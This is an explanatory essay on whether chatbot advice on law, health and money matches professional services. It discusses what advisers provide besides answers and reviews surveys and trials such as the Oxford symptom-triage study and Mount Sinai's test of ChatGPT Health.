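# Whether AI legal, medical and financial advice is equivalent to the human service it replaces

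## What a professional adviser provides besides an answer

Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers sell expert help with a person's own case. Many people now take the same questions to a consumer chatbot, a product that a company offers directly to the public with no professional in between. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that has learned from text to answer questions in ordinary language. Its answers cost little or nothing and are available at any hour. It is harder to say whether they are worth as much as the professional service. A professional's fee buys more than an answer, but the human service also has faults, and many people never receive it.

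### The parts of the service

A professional service has at least nine parts: questions to draw out the client's situation, judgement, the advice itself, action on the client's behalf, referral, confidentiality, loyalty, a licence the adviser can lose, and insured liability. A client with a simple question may never notice most of them.

Elicitation means drawing out the facts that matter, including those the client does not know are relevant. Financial advisers do this with a structured interview and a questionnaire about risk. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, surveyed more than 4,100 advice firms in 2025 and found that around 80% use an external questionnaire to help judge how much loss a client could bear. A chatbot works mostly from what the user types. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write their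 own requests for advice on spending and investing, submitted these to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and simulated the finances of people who followed the replies year after year. They then substituted their own prompt, which set out all of the simulated person's circumstances, stated assumptions about the economy and asked for advice of a regulated professional standard. The same model's advice moved closer to what economic theory recommends, with steadier spending over a lifetime and fewer rules of thumb. Because the new prompt changed several things at once, the result does not isolate the effect of the missing facts, but it suggests that the users' prompts accounted for part of the gap between the original advice and the theory.

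Judgement is deciding what the facts mean for a particular client and noticing when a standard rule does not fit. The same simulations showed weaknesses in the model's judgement. When a person lost a job, the model advised cutting spending too sharply, even if the person had enough savings to cover the gap. It also let the mix of investments drift with the market when theory calls for rebalancing, and the fuller prompt did not fix that.

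Of the things a professional adviser provides, chatbots most plainly supply the advice itself. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, by the UK law reform charity JUSTICE working with the Administrative Fairness Lab, draws on real conversations that 77 people had with chatbots about legal disputes. They asked about tenancy deposits, unfair dismissal and what to expect in court. One pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language".

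Acting for the client is a different kind of work. Another participant asked the chatbot for a phone script after a bailiff contacted them about council tax on a property they had left months earlier. A lawyer could have made the call. Markovich (2026), in *Scaling Justice*, adds that human helpers can improve how clerks, judges and opposing parties treat a person who has no lawyer. Better information would not necessarily have that effect.

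Referral means telling someone that they need a different or more urgent kind of help and where to get it. Family doctors do much of their good this way, by spotting patients who should be in hospital. In one test, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health directed patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to an evaluation one or two days later, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026).

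Legal advice offers the clearest example of confidentiality. Attorney-client privilege generally prevents an opponent from obtaining what a client tells a lawyer. The privilege does not cover conversations with an AI system, and no US federal or state law gave those conversations similar protection as of late 2025, the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025) reported. Its article described a poll of 1,000 chatbot users by Kolmogorov Law, a Californian firm, in which half did not know that a court could compel disclosure of their chats. A law firm has an interest in that finding. Still, a person who types out a frank account of a dispute, including the parts that hurt their case, may be creating evidence that the other side can use.

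A fiduciary duty, the strictest form of loyalty, legally requires an adviser to put the client's interests before their own. Bobbi Rebell, a certified financial planner interviewed in *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (Morga, 2026), said, "There's no AI that is a fiduciary." Her point is about law, and advice may be sound without the duty. Choukhmane and colleagues found that the model steered people mostly into diversified share funds, with very little in single companies or cryptocurrency, although they had thought chatbots built to hold people's attention might tell users what they wanted to hear. The same paper cites human advisers' record of conflicts of interest and misconduct as known limits on the quality of professional advice. A fiduciary duty gives a wronged client grounds for complaint and presumably deters some advisers, but it does not make all of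 them loyal.

A licence matters because the adviser can lose it. If a tribunal strikes a doctor off the medical register, that doctor can no longer practise. This protects future patients, and the prospect of it gives other doctors a reason to be careful. A general-purpose chatbot has no career to lose, although the company behind it has a reputation and a business at stake.

Insured liability can compensate clients after they are harmed. A professional whose work falls below the standard the law expects may owe the client damages, and professional indemnity insurance (malpractice insurance, in US medicine) provides money to pay them. UK investors can also turn to a financial ombudsman and a compensation scheme. People who use a general-purpose chatbot to choose investments have neither, and many do not know it. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a July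 2026 survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying them. Among them, 32% wrongly believed they could get compensation from the ombudsman or the compensation scheme if AI advice went wrong, and 44% thought AI-generated financial information was regulated.

### Why clients cannot simply compare

Clients often cannot find out whether AI or human advice is better by trying both, because expert advice is often what economists call a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Buyers can judge other goods before paying, as with a chair, or after using them, as with a restaurant meal. A patient who recovers after taking a prescribed antibiotic does not know whether the drug worked or the infection would have cleared by itself, and a client who loses in court does not know whether another lawyer would have won.

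The seller of a credence good knows more than the buyer about what the buyer needs. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, describes three ways an expert can exploit that gap: doing too little, doing more than the case requires, or charging for more than was done. Erlei also concludes from earlier experiments that liability is the one rule that reliably keeps such markets working, though courts and regulators enforce it imperfectly. On this account, an LLM that people consult directly becomes one more expert whose expertise they cannot evaluate. A free chatbot can hardly overcharge, but it can still do too little by reassuring someone whose case is serious.

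This is also why satisfaction surveys are limited evidence of the quality of advice. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 47% of those who used chatbots for health found the information extremely or very helpful and only 5% found it unhelpful. For human advisers, the FCA reports that 85% of people who took financial advice were confident in it. Neither figure measures whether the advice was right, because a person who received bad advice and never found out would give the same answer as one who was well served.

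### Equivalent to what

Since clients cannot make the comparison, researchers have to, and they must first choose what to compare the AI with. The obvious choices are a good professional, an average one, a web search, and no help at all.

If a chatbot is equivalent to a good professional, a person with full access to expert care loses nothing by switching to it. Few studies of advice alone could show this, because most of the parts of the service described above lie outside the advice. Equivalence to an average professional is a weaker claim because it allows for human error, including missed diagnoses and recommendations of expensive funds that pay the adviser a commission. A search engine does not interview the user and owes them no duty, so a comparison with web search is mostly about whether the chatbot's explanation is more accurate and easier to act on. If the alternative is no help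 at all, the chatbot's advice only has to do more good than harm, but it can fail to do so, because bad advice can leave a person worse off than no advice.

Choukhmane and colleagues found that following the model's recommendations would bring most respondents' behaviour closer to economic theory. More than 99% of the simulated people would own shares, and virtually everyone over 30 would have a sizeable cushion of savings, which many respondents lacked. The advice still fell short of theory in the ways described above, so it was better than what most respondents were doing but worse than the best available plan. The study did not put the same cases to human advisers, and it assumed that people would follow the model's advice, though real people often do not.

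Markovich, who directs the Justice Technology Association, a trade body, argues for a lower standard of comparison, on the grounds that lawyers make mistakes, printed self-help guides go out of date, friends and online forums are often wrong, and for many people the realistic alternative is no help. This seems right if the question is whether people are better off, since someone who was never going to see a lawyer loses nothing when a chatbot fails to match one. It is less convincing as a standard for an organisation that sets up a chatbot for vulnerable people. Claudia Johnson of Western Washington University, whom Markovich quotes on the other side, asks what rate of error would be acceptable there and points to the organisation's duty of care. The same product also serves both people who have a doctor and people who do not, and a comparison that is fair for one group may be too lenient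 for the other.

### How many people ask, and how many go without

Which comparator is realistic depends on what people would otherwise have done. In health, use is now very large. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) put it at more than 40 million people worldwide every day in January 2026, and a quarter of the company's 800 million regular users every week. By July the company's weekly figure was over 300 million people, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026). These are the company's own counts. Independent US surveys agree on the general scale:

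- Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.
- The health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% use AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier.
- West Health (2026), reporting a survey with Gallup from late 2025, put the share who had ever used AI for health at one in four, or over 66 million people.

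Most of this use does not obviously replace a doctor, since more than half of the recent users in the West Health survey consulted AI before or after seeing one. But HealthDay (2026) reported from the same survey that, of those who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, 27% said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they were unable to. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that one in five users gave cost or access as a major reason for using AI. Even people who have a doctor cannot reach one at midnight, and OpenAI says that seven in ten US health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, when the alternative may be to wait until morning.

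JUSTICE surveyed 3,287 people in the UK between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the past two years, 16.3% had used a chatbot for help. Only 6% of these chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone, and on average they used 3.7 sources of help, against 1.9 for people with disputes who had not used one. Most people in both groups had not consulted a solicitor, but chatbot users were less likely to have done so (33.9% against 44.6%). This difference does not show that chatbots replaced solicitors, because people who cannot afford a solicitor may be the ones who turn to chatbots, and chatbot users were also younger.

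Estimates of how many people use AI for help with money depend on what the survey asks. In a spring 2026 Gallup poll of 5,075 US adults, reported by Morga, about one in five of those who had sought financial advice in the past year had used AI. About a third had gone to a professional adviser, 35% had gone to a relative, and 73% had done their own research online. For most Americans who want financial advice, then, a chatbot replaces or supplements a web search. Scottish Financial News' *Over 28 million adults now using AI tools* reports a Lloyds Banking Group survey in which 56% of UK adults had used AI in the past year to help manage their money, but managing money includes much more than seeking advice.

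According to the FCA, only about 9% of UK consumers, or 4.6 million people, take financial advice. Financial Planning Today's *16m people may not be getting the financial advice they need* reports the FCA's estimate that another 15.8 million people, 29% of adults, may have needed regulated advice in 2024 but did not get it. The estimate covers only people with at least £10,000 in savings, investments or certain pensions, so it leaves out people whose problem is debt. Free guidance fills some of the gap. The FCA's *More people have bank accounts* reports that 17% had used a government-backed service such as MoneyHelper in the previous year.

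The surveys do not show that people with the least access to professionals use chatbots most. Pew found that 48% of upper-income adults used them for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults, and JUSTICE found that chatbot users were more likely than others to have a job. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed a sample of conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, and classed about 6% as requests for personal guidance. Of these, 27% concerned health and 11% personal finance. Some users wrote that they had come because they could not reach or afford a professional, but the company says it cannot tell from transcripts whom people would have asked instead.

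### A simple account of what advice is worth

The considerations so far pull in different directions, and a small formula helps to keep track of them. Let the value of advice, compared with getting no help, be

V = pB − qL(1 − r) − c

Here p is the chance that the client receives right advice and acts on it, and B is the benefit of doing so. The chance of acting on harmful advice is q, and L is the resulting loss. The client recovers a share r of that loss through liability and pays a price c for the advice. In the remaining cases the advice changes nothing. Getting no help has a value of 0 by definition.

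A professional's good elicitation and judgement raise p and lower q. Acting for the client also raises p, because a lawyer who files the form removes the chance that the client never files it. Referral lowers q when L is largest. Loyalty and the threat of losing a licence should also lower q, and insured liability raises r.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has p = 0.7, q = 0.1, r = 0 and c = 0, and a professional has p = 0.85, q = 0.03, r = 0.5 and c = 800. Let the benefit B be 2,000. If the possible loss is 5,000, the chatbot is worth 1,400 − 500 = 900 and the professional is worth 1,700 − 75 − 800 = 825, so the chatbot is worth slightly more despite giving worse advice. If the possible loss is 50,000, the professional is worth more.

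| | Loss of 5,000 | Loss of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 900 | −3,600 |
| Professional | 825 | 150 |
| No help | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, the two services are worth the same when the loss is about 5,900, and the chatbot is worse than no help when the loss is above 14,000. So even if a chatbot has the same error rate on both questions, a person could be right to ask it about a minor consumer complaint and badly wrong to ask it about chest pain.

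Liability accounts for much of a professional's value when the potential loss is large. If r were removed and nothing else changed, the professional's value at a loss of 50,000 would fall from 150 to −600. But a free chatbot that matched the professional on both p and q would be worth 200 at that loss, more than the professional, even with no liability, because the expected compensation (750) is less than the fee (800). Large enough improvements in accuracy can therefore make up for the lack of liability.

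Price matters just as much. The FCA describes a typical UK financial adviser as earning £2,000 in revenue per client, from clients with £250,000 each. If the fee in the example were 2,000 instead of 800, the professional would beat the chatbot only when the possible loss exceeded 20,000. Both the benefit and the loss may well be large enough to justify that fee for someone with £250,000 invested, but someone with £10,000 would spend a fifth of their savings on it.

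The formula has no term for confidentiality, although a disclosed conversation can do damage even when the advice was right. Because it averages outcomes, it also treats a one-in-ten chance of ruin like a moderate certain loss, which makes risky advice look better than it is when the client could not recover from the bad outcome. In practice, r is probably lower than the law would suggest, because clients must discover a harm before they can claim for it, and with a credence good many never will. Price is also the only quantity in the formula that clients can reliably see before deciding whom to ask.

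## Members of the public using chatbots to judge their symptoms

For someone with a new symptom, the most important advice is often whether to see a doctor, and how soon. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a KFF poll in which 41% of US adults who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. The most direct test of whether chatbots help with this decision is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2026). It compared the decisions of people who consulted a chatbot with those of people who used whatever they would normally use at home.

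### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about a person falling ill in everyday life, with conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Each scenario included details irrelevant to the illness, so participants had to work out what mattered. The doctors revised each one until all three agreed on the right course of action, chosen from a five-step scale based on the UK health service: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner (GP), urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The researchers combined these lists and used them to mark participants' answers.

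Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different LLM: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group could use any source, and most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Participants worked through up to two scenarios as though the symptoms were their own. For each, they chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers collected 600 responses per group.

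The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%, much better than participants did using the same models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
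| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports that the control group named a relevant condition in 47% of cases, significantly more often than any of the chatbot groups. Its members were also more likely to name the serious "red flag" conditions that the doctors had listed. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action. About 43% of all responses were right, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. With 600 responses per group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is roughly six percentage points, so the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm. In all four groups,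 participants tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had.

Bean and colleagues write in their summary of the trial that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement. That fairly describes the results on naming conditions, but the chatbots made no detectable difference to people's decisions about what to do next, which matter more to a patient's safety.

The models themselves were also weaker at triage than at diagnosis. Adam Mahdi, the senior author, argues in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the problem was interaction with people, because the models were already so accurate that it would be hard to improve their medical knowledge. This holds for diagnosis, but for triage, a participant who passed on every detail and followed every recommendation would still have chosen wrongly about 44% of the time.

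### Where the advice was lost

The conversations show how the success rate fell from 95% to less than 35%. When participants described the scenarios in their own words, the models mentioned a relevant condition 69% of the time on average. Participants then left about half of those correct suggestions out of their final answers. This second loss was larger, in percentage points, than the drop from 95% to 69%.

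Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant gave only part of the necessary information in the first message. Seven of these participants added more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and nine did not. In a gallstones scenario, for example, one participant told Command R+ about severe stomach pains lasting an hour but did not say where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

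Patients, like legal clients, often do not know which facts matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's vague or misleading account and a description that a clinician can use. Doctors close this gap by taking a history, which consists largely of asking questions. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and history, before any examination or test, agreed with the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

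Some participants made the models' task harder. Several asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the possible replies. One seems to have withheld information to check the model's suggestions against it. The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, the model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the participant gave more detail. In two others, the model focused its reply on one incidental term, "pre-eclampsia" in one case and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. One model gave a UK participant an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

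Participants also had difficulty choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition more often than the other two models, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. Two participants seem to have judged the advice as they would a person's. One of them said the AI "seemed pretty confident".

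This is the credence-good problem within a single conversation. A person who could tell which of two suggested conditions was right would have needed the advice less. Some participants corrected a model. One, given a scenario about renal colic (pain from a kidney stone), steered Llama 3 away from an early misreading and reached the right conclusion. But GPT-4o's users were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs for medical purposes, even though their decisions had been no better.

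### Two descriptions of one brain bleed

One scenario described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke in which blood leaks into the space around the brain. It needs emergency treatment. Two participants described the symptoms to GPT-4o in similar words and received opposite advice. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints both exchanges.

The first participant reported a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down, and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache. It recommended resting in a dark room, drinking fluids, taking over-the-counter painkillers, and seeing a healthcare professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse. The other participant had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", also with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and asked what to do. GPT-4o listed meningitis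 and brain haemorrhage as possible causes and told the participant to go to an emergency room or call emergency services.

Andrew Bean, the lead author, commented that "very, very small words make very big differences." The word "suddenly" matters medically, though, because sudden onset is one of the main signs that distinguish a bleed from a migraine. A doctor would also treat the two messages differently. GPT-4o's mistake was in its reply to the first message. A bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis however it began, so that message already gave grounds for urgent care. GPT-4o also did not ask how quickly the headache had come on. The scenario gave the participant that information, and one question would probably have elicited it.

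In the trial's accuracy figures, the first participant's advice counts as no worse than sending someone with a cold to a GP, although only the missed bleed is likely to be fatal.

### Old models and invented illnesses

The models were out of date when Nature Medicine published the trial in February 2026. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had phased out the version tested and that its current models were significantly better at health questions. Bean and colleagues accept that their results are only a lower bound on what newer models can do, but they doubt that improving the models' medical knowledge will necessarily help users.

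The researchers also tested the models on medical licensing questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where its users scored below 20%. When they replaced the participants with an LLM instructed to act as a patient, these simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants did. The simulated patients' scores also did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. High marks on either kind of test are therefore weak evidence that a new model's users will decide well.

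It is also unclear whether the models themselves quickly got better at triage. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, ten times each. The models had to choose between emergency care, other medical care and self-care. The most accurate model was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. That test dates from 2025 and involved no lay users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a more recent product, also without lay users.

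The participants were also not ill. They received £2.25 each to think about an invented patient. Ethan Goh of Stanford University told the New York Times that people may behave differently when the question concerns their own health. The direction of this bias is unclear. Real patients have a stronger motive to get the answer right and can answer questions that a written scenario does not cover. But they may be frightened or in pain, and they have no written description of the relevant symptoms to work from.

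The control group could use web search, which is the right comparison for most users because anyone who can open a chatbot can also open a search engine. It may have been hard to beat, since UK participants could turn to the NHS website, a free and reliable source that people in many other countries lack. The comparison is also harder to repeat now than in autumn 2024, when search engines made only limited use of AI summaries. A control group today would often see text from an LLM at the top of its search results.

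### Later trials with real symptoms

If users leave out important facts, a chatbot that asks for them should do better. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested this on people with symptoms of their own. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users, recruited in the United States between June 2025 and April 2026, to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, much as an ordinary chatbot does. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, using either standard history-taking questions or questions the model chose.

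The researchers checked whether the chatbot's top five suggestions included the diagnosis that participants reported receiving from a clinician. The versions that interviewed participants were on average 27.6% more accurate than the version that let the user lead. Those that asked standard medical questions reached 77.5% accuracy and those that chose their own questions reached 72.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model's training seems to have mattered less here than the instruction to ask questions.

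This is good evidence that interviewing reduces the first loss in the Oxford trial, between what the patient knows and what the model suggests, but it does not show that the overall gap has closed. The scores of 72% to 78% measure the chatbot's suggestions, so the most comparable Oxford figure is the 66% to 73% of conversations in which a model mentioned a relevant condition. Breda and colleagues did not measure which suggestion users believed or whether they sought the right care. Fewer than one in ten participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, and some of them may have known it before they described their symptoms. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also old by the time the study ended.

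An earlier German trial did measure users' decisions. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, asked lay people to judge how urgently a case needed care before and after using either an LLM or a symptom-assessment app, which takes the user through a series of questions. With a high-performing app, the share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. There was no such improvement with the LLM. The result fits the idea that structured questions help, but it may not apply to apps in general, whose accuracy varies widely. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), a systematic review of 19 studies, found that app accuracy ranged from 11.5% to about 90%.

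Ordinary chatbots may also be asking more follow-up questions. OpenAI told the New York Times that its current models were about six times more likely to ask one than the earlier version. The company did not give the starting rate in that account, so the current rate could still be low. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a baseline chatbot asked a clarifying question in 8.0% of its first replies, compared with 87.7% for Google's experimental Wayfinding AI. People who tried both on their own health questions found Wayfinding more helpful, but the comparison measured their satisfaction, not whether they made better decisions.

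Evidence about what patients actually do is scarcer:

- Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of both patients' intentions and the care they went on to receive. Use of an AI symptom-assessment platform reduced their uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services. The platform was a dedicated tool, so the finding may not carry over to general chatbots.
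- *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 completed sessions in 2025 on Symptomate, a free public symptom checker. Users chose for themselves between a questionnaire and an LLM conversation, and they reported only what they intended to do next.
- *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared structured AI agents with a plain chatbot for patients in the United States. These patients already had a visit coming up, so the trial does not test whether a chatbot helps people decide to seek care.

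*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a September 2026 review, likewise found that studies of whether people follow chatbot advice relied mostly on what people said they would do. None of these studies repeats the Oxford comparison with a leading 2026 model, so it is unknown whether people using such a model now make better decisions than people using a search engine. Hutnyan (2026) writes in *Patient use of AI chatbots* that "next to nothing" is currently known about patients who use general-purpose chatbots for their own care.

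### A trial without a doctor

Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the Oxford trial, concluded from it that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician", as quoted in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*. She may well be right, but no participant consulted a physician. The doctors in the trial wrote the scenarios and set the correct answers, revising each scenario until they agreed. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of how often a GP with ten minutes and an anxious patient would reach the same answer. Breda and colleagues cite an estimate that 10–15% of clinical encounters result in a diagnostic error.

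The chatbots' users chose the wrong course of action more than half the time, on cases that three doctors considered unambiguous. A competent doctor who could question the patient still seems unlikely to do that badly. This is indirect evidence against equivalence, and it applies to the models of 2024. The trial directly compared chatbots with web search, and found that chatbot users did about as well at choosing what to do but worse at identifying what was wrong. Because the trial had no group without help, it cannot show whether a chatbot is better than nothing.

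In the Fitbit study, clinicians read the chatbot's conversations and wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses. The chatbot's lists were significantly more accurate, but the clinicians could not question or examine the patient or see their records. The comparison suggests that the model was better at interpreting a fixed set of facts. It does not show that a patient would do better with the chatbot than in a consultation, where deciding which facts to ask for is one of the doctor's main skills.

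*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, comes closer to the missing comparison. It randomly assigned lay people to use an LLM or a search engine, and the trial registry lists it as completed. According to the registry summary on Syfrah, the LLM is DeepSeek, and the trial also includes comparisons with the LLM alone and with the decisions doctors would make. Like the Oxford trial, it uses written cases.

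## Whether ChatGPT Health sends emergencies to hospital

The Oxford trial measured what people decided after consulting a chatbot. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, tested a chatbot's recommendations directly, without involving members of the public. They chose ChatGPT Health, the part of ChatGPT for medical questions that OpenAI launched on January 7, 2026. OpenAI says the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", Healthcare Brew (2026) reported. But the company also said it could recommend how urgently a user should see a clinician, which is triage.

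The test became known for finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. That figure comes from only two illnesses, and a reanalysis has since found that such figures depend heavily on how researchers ask for the answer.

### The Mount Sinai test

Ramaswamy and colleagues, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the product on 30 medical scenarios from 21 specialties. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. The researchers entered each of the 60 versions 16 times, each time in a new conversation, which produced 960 responses. They varied the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as a lack of insurance.

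The product had to choose one of four levels: monitor at home (A), see a doctor in the next few weeks (B), see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (C), or go to the emergency room now (D). Three doctors on the team had set the correct level for each vignette, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. For half the vignettes they chose a single level, and for the other half they accepted either of two adjacent levels. These are the results for the vignettes with a single correct level:

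| Correct level | Responses | Right | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency room now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health recommended more urgent care than necessary in most minor cases. It did so 95.3% of the time without test results and 34.4% of the time with them. People at home seldom have test results, so the higher figure is probably closer to ordinary use. Some of this caution seems reasonable, though. One of the four minor scenarios was bright red rectal bleeding in a young adult, and the product recommended seeing a doctor in 31 of 32 responses.

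ChatGPT Health sent people without an emergency to the emergency room in 35 of the 160 responses to level C cases, although Healthcare Brew wrote that it never did this. Most of the 35 responses concerned Bell's palsy, a weakness of one side of the face that can look like a stroke.

A relative's reassurance had no significant effect when a case had only one correct level of urgency. When two levels were acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without one. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, so the remarks seem to have reduced the advice's consistency more than its caution. Race and gender had no significant effect either, although the test was too small to rule out an effect.

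### Two illnesses behind the headline figure

Only four of the 60 vignettes had the emergency room as their single correct answer: two versions of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis. Each was tested in 16 variants, giving 64 responses, and ChatGPT Health chose level C in 33 of them.

Of the 33 errors, 28 involved asthma and five involved ketoacidosis. ChatGPT Health sent the patient with ketoacidosis to the emergency room in 27 of 32 responses, so press reports that it failed to do so describe a minority of its answers. All five ketoacidosis errors came in the version of the case with laboratory results. In those responses, it recognised early or mild ketoacidosis but recommended care within 24 to 48 hours. Ramaswamy and colleagues regard even mild ketoacidosis as an emergency by definition.

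The asthma patient was 36, had been wheezing for 12 hours, and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the fuller version of the case, the patient's oxygen was low, carbon dioxide was slightly raised, and peak flow (how fast a person can breathe out) was 320 litres a minute against a personal best of 520. The researchers read this combination as a sign that breathing might soon fail. ChatGPT Health's answers often mentioned that the patient could still speak in full sentences and was not using the neck muscles to breathe. It seems to have based its advice on how ill the patient was at that moment and given too little weight to how the attack was likely to progress.

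One of the journal's peer reviewers objected that four vignettes were very few for the paper's main claim. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the sample was small but the failures were "not ambiguous". They also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis, and a tear in the aorta. The product sent the patient to the emergency room in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 responses lowers the under-triage rate from 51.6% to 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often the product misses real emergencies, because the researchers chose the mix of cases.

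The textbook cases may also be less useful for judging the product's value than one would expect from their number, because someone with a sudden paralysed arm is likely to call an ambulance without consulting a chatbot. A person whose inhaler has only partly worked is more likely to wonder whether to wait, and the product got that case wrong.

The same reviewer pointed out that the 16 variants hardly changed the answers, so the product had not really faced 960 separate tests. An alternative is to count only the reference version of each vignette, in which the patient is a white man with no reassuring relative and no barrier to care. The product then missed one of the four emergencies (25%), the asthma attack with test results. But this figure depends heavily on which variant is counted. With symptoms alone, the product under-triaged the asthma attack in every variant except the reference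 version, or 15 of 16.

### Alerts about suicide

ChatGPT Health can also display a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline in the United States. The researchers tested this with seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, again using two versions of each scenario and 16 variants of each version, and the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. For one patient who had thought of a method, it appeared all 16 times when the message described only symptoms and never when the message also included normal laboratory results.

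The alert banner had no clear relationship to risk, which is a serious fault in a safety feature. It appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) when the patient had a method in mind and in 25 of 128 (20%) when the patient did not. These totals do not quite support the statement by Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The written advice was better than the banner. In the psychiatric cases with a single correct triage level, the product under-triaged one response in 64.

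### Testing the format of the question

The Mount Sinai prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to reply with a short explanation, a letter from A to D, and a percentage for its confidence. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. Patients do not usually ask for a letter, and Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much these instructions mattered. They tested general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work.

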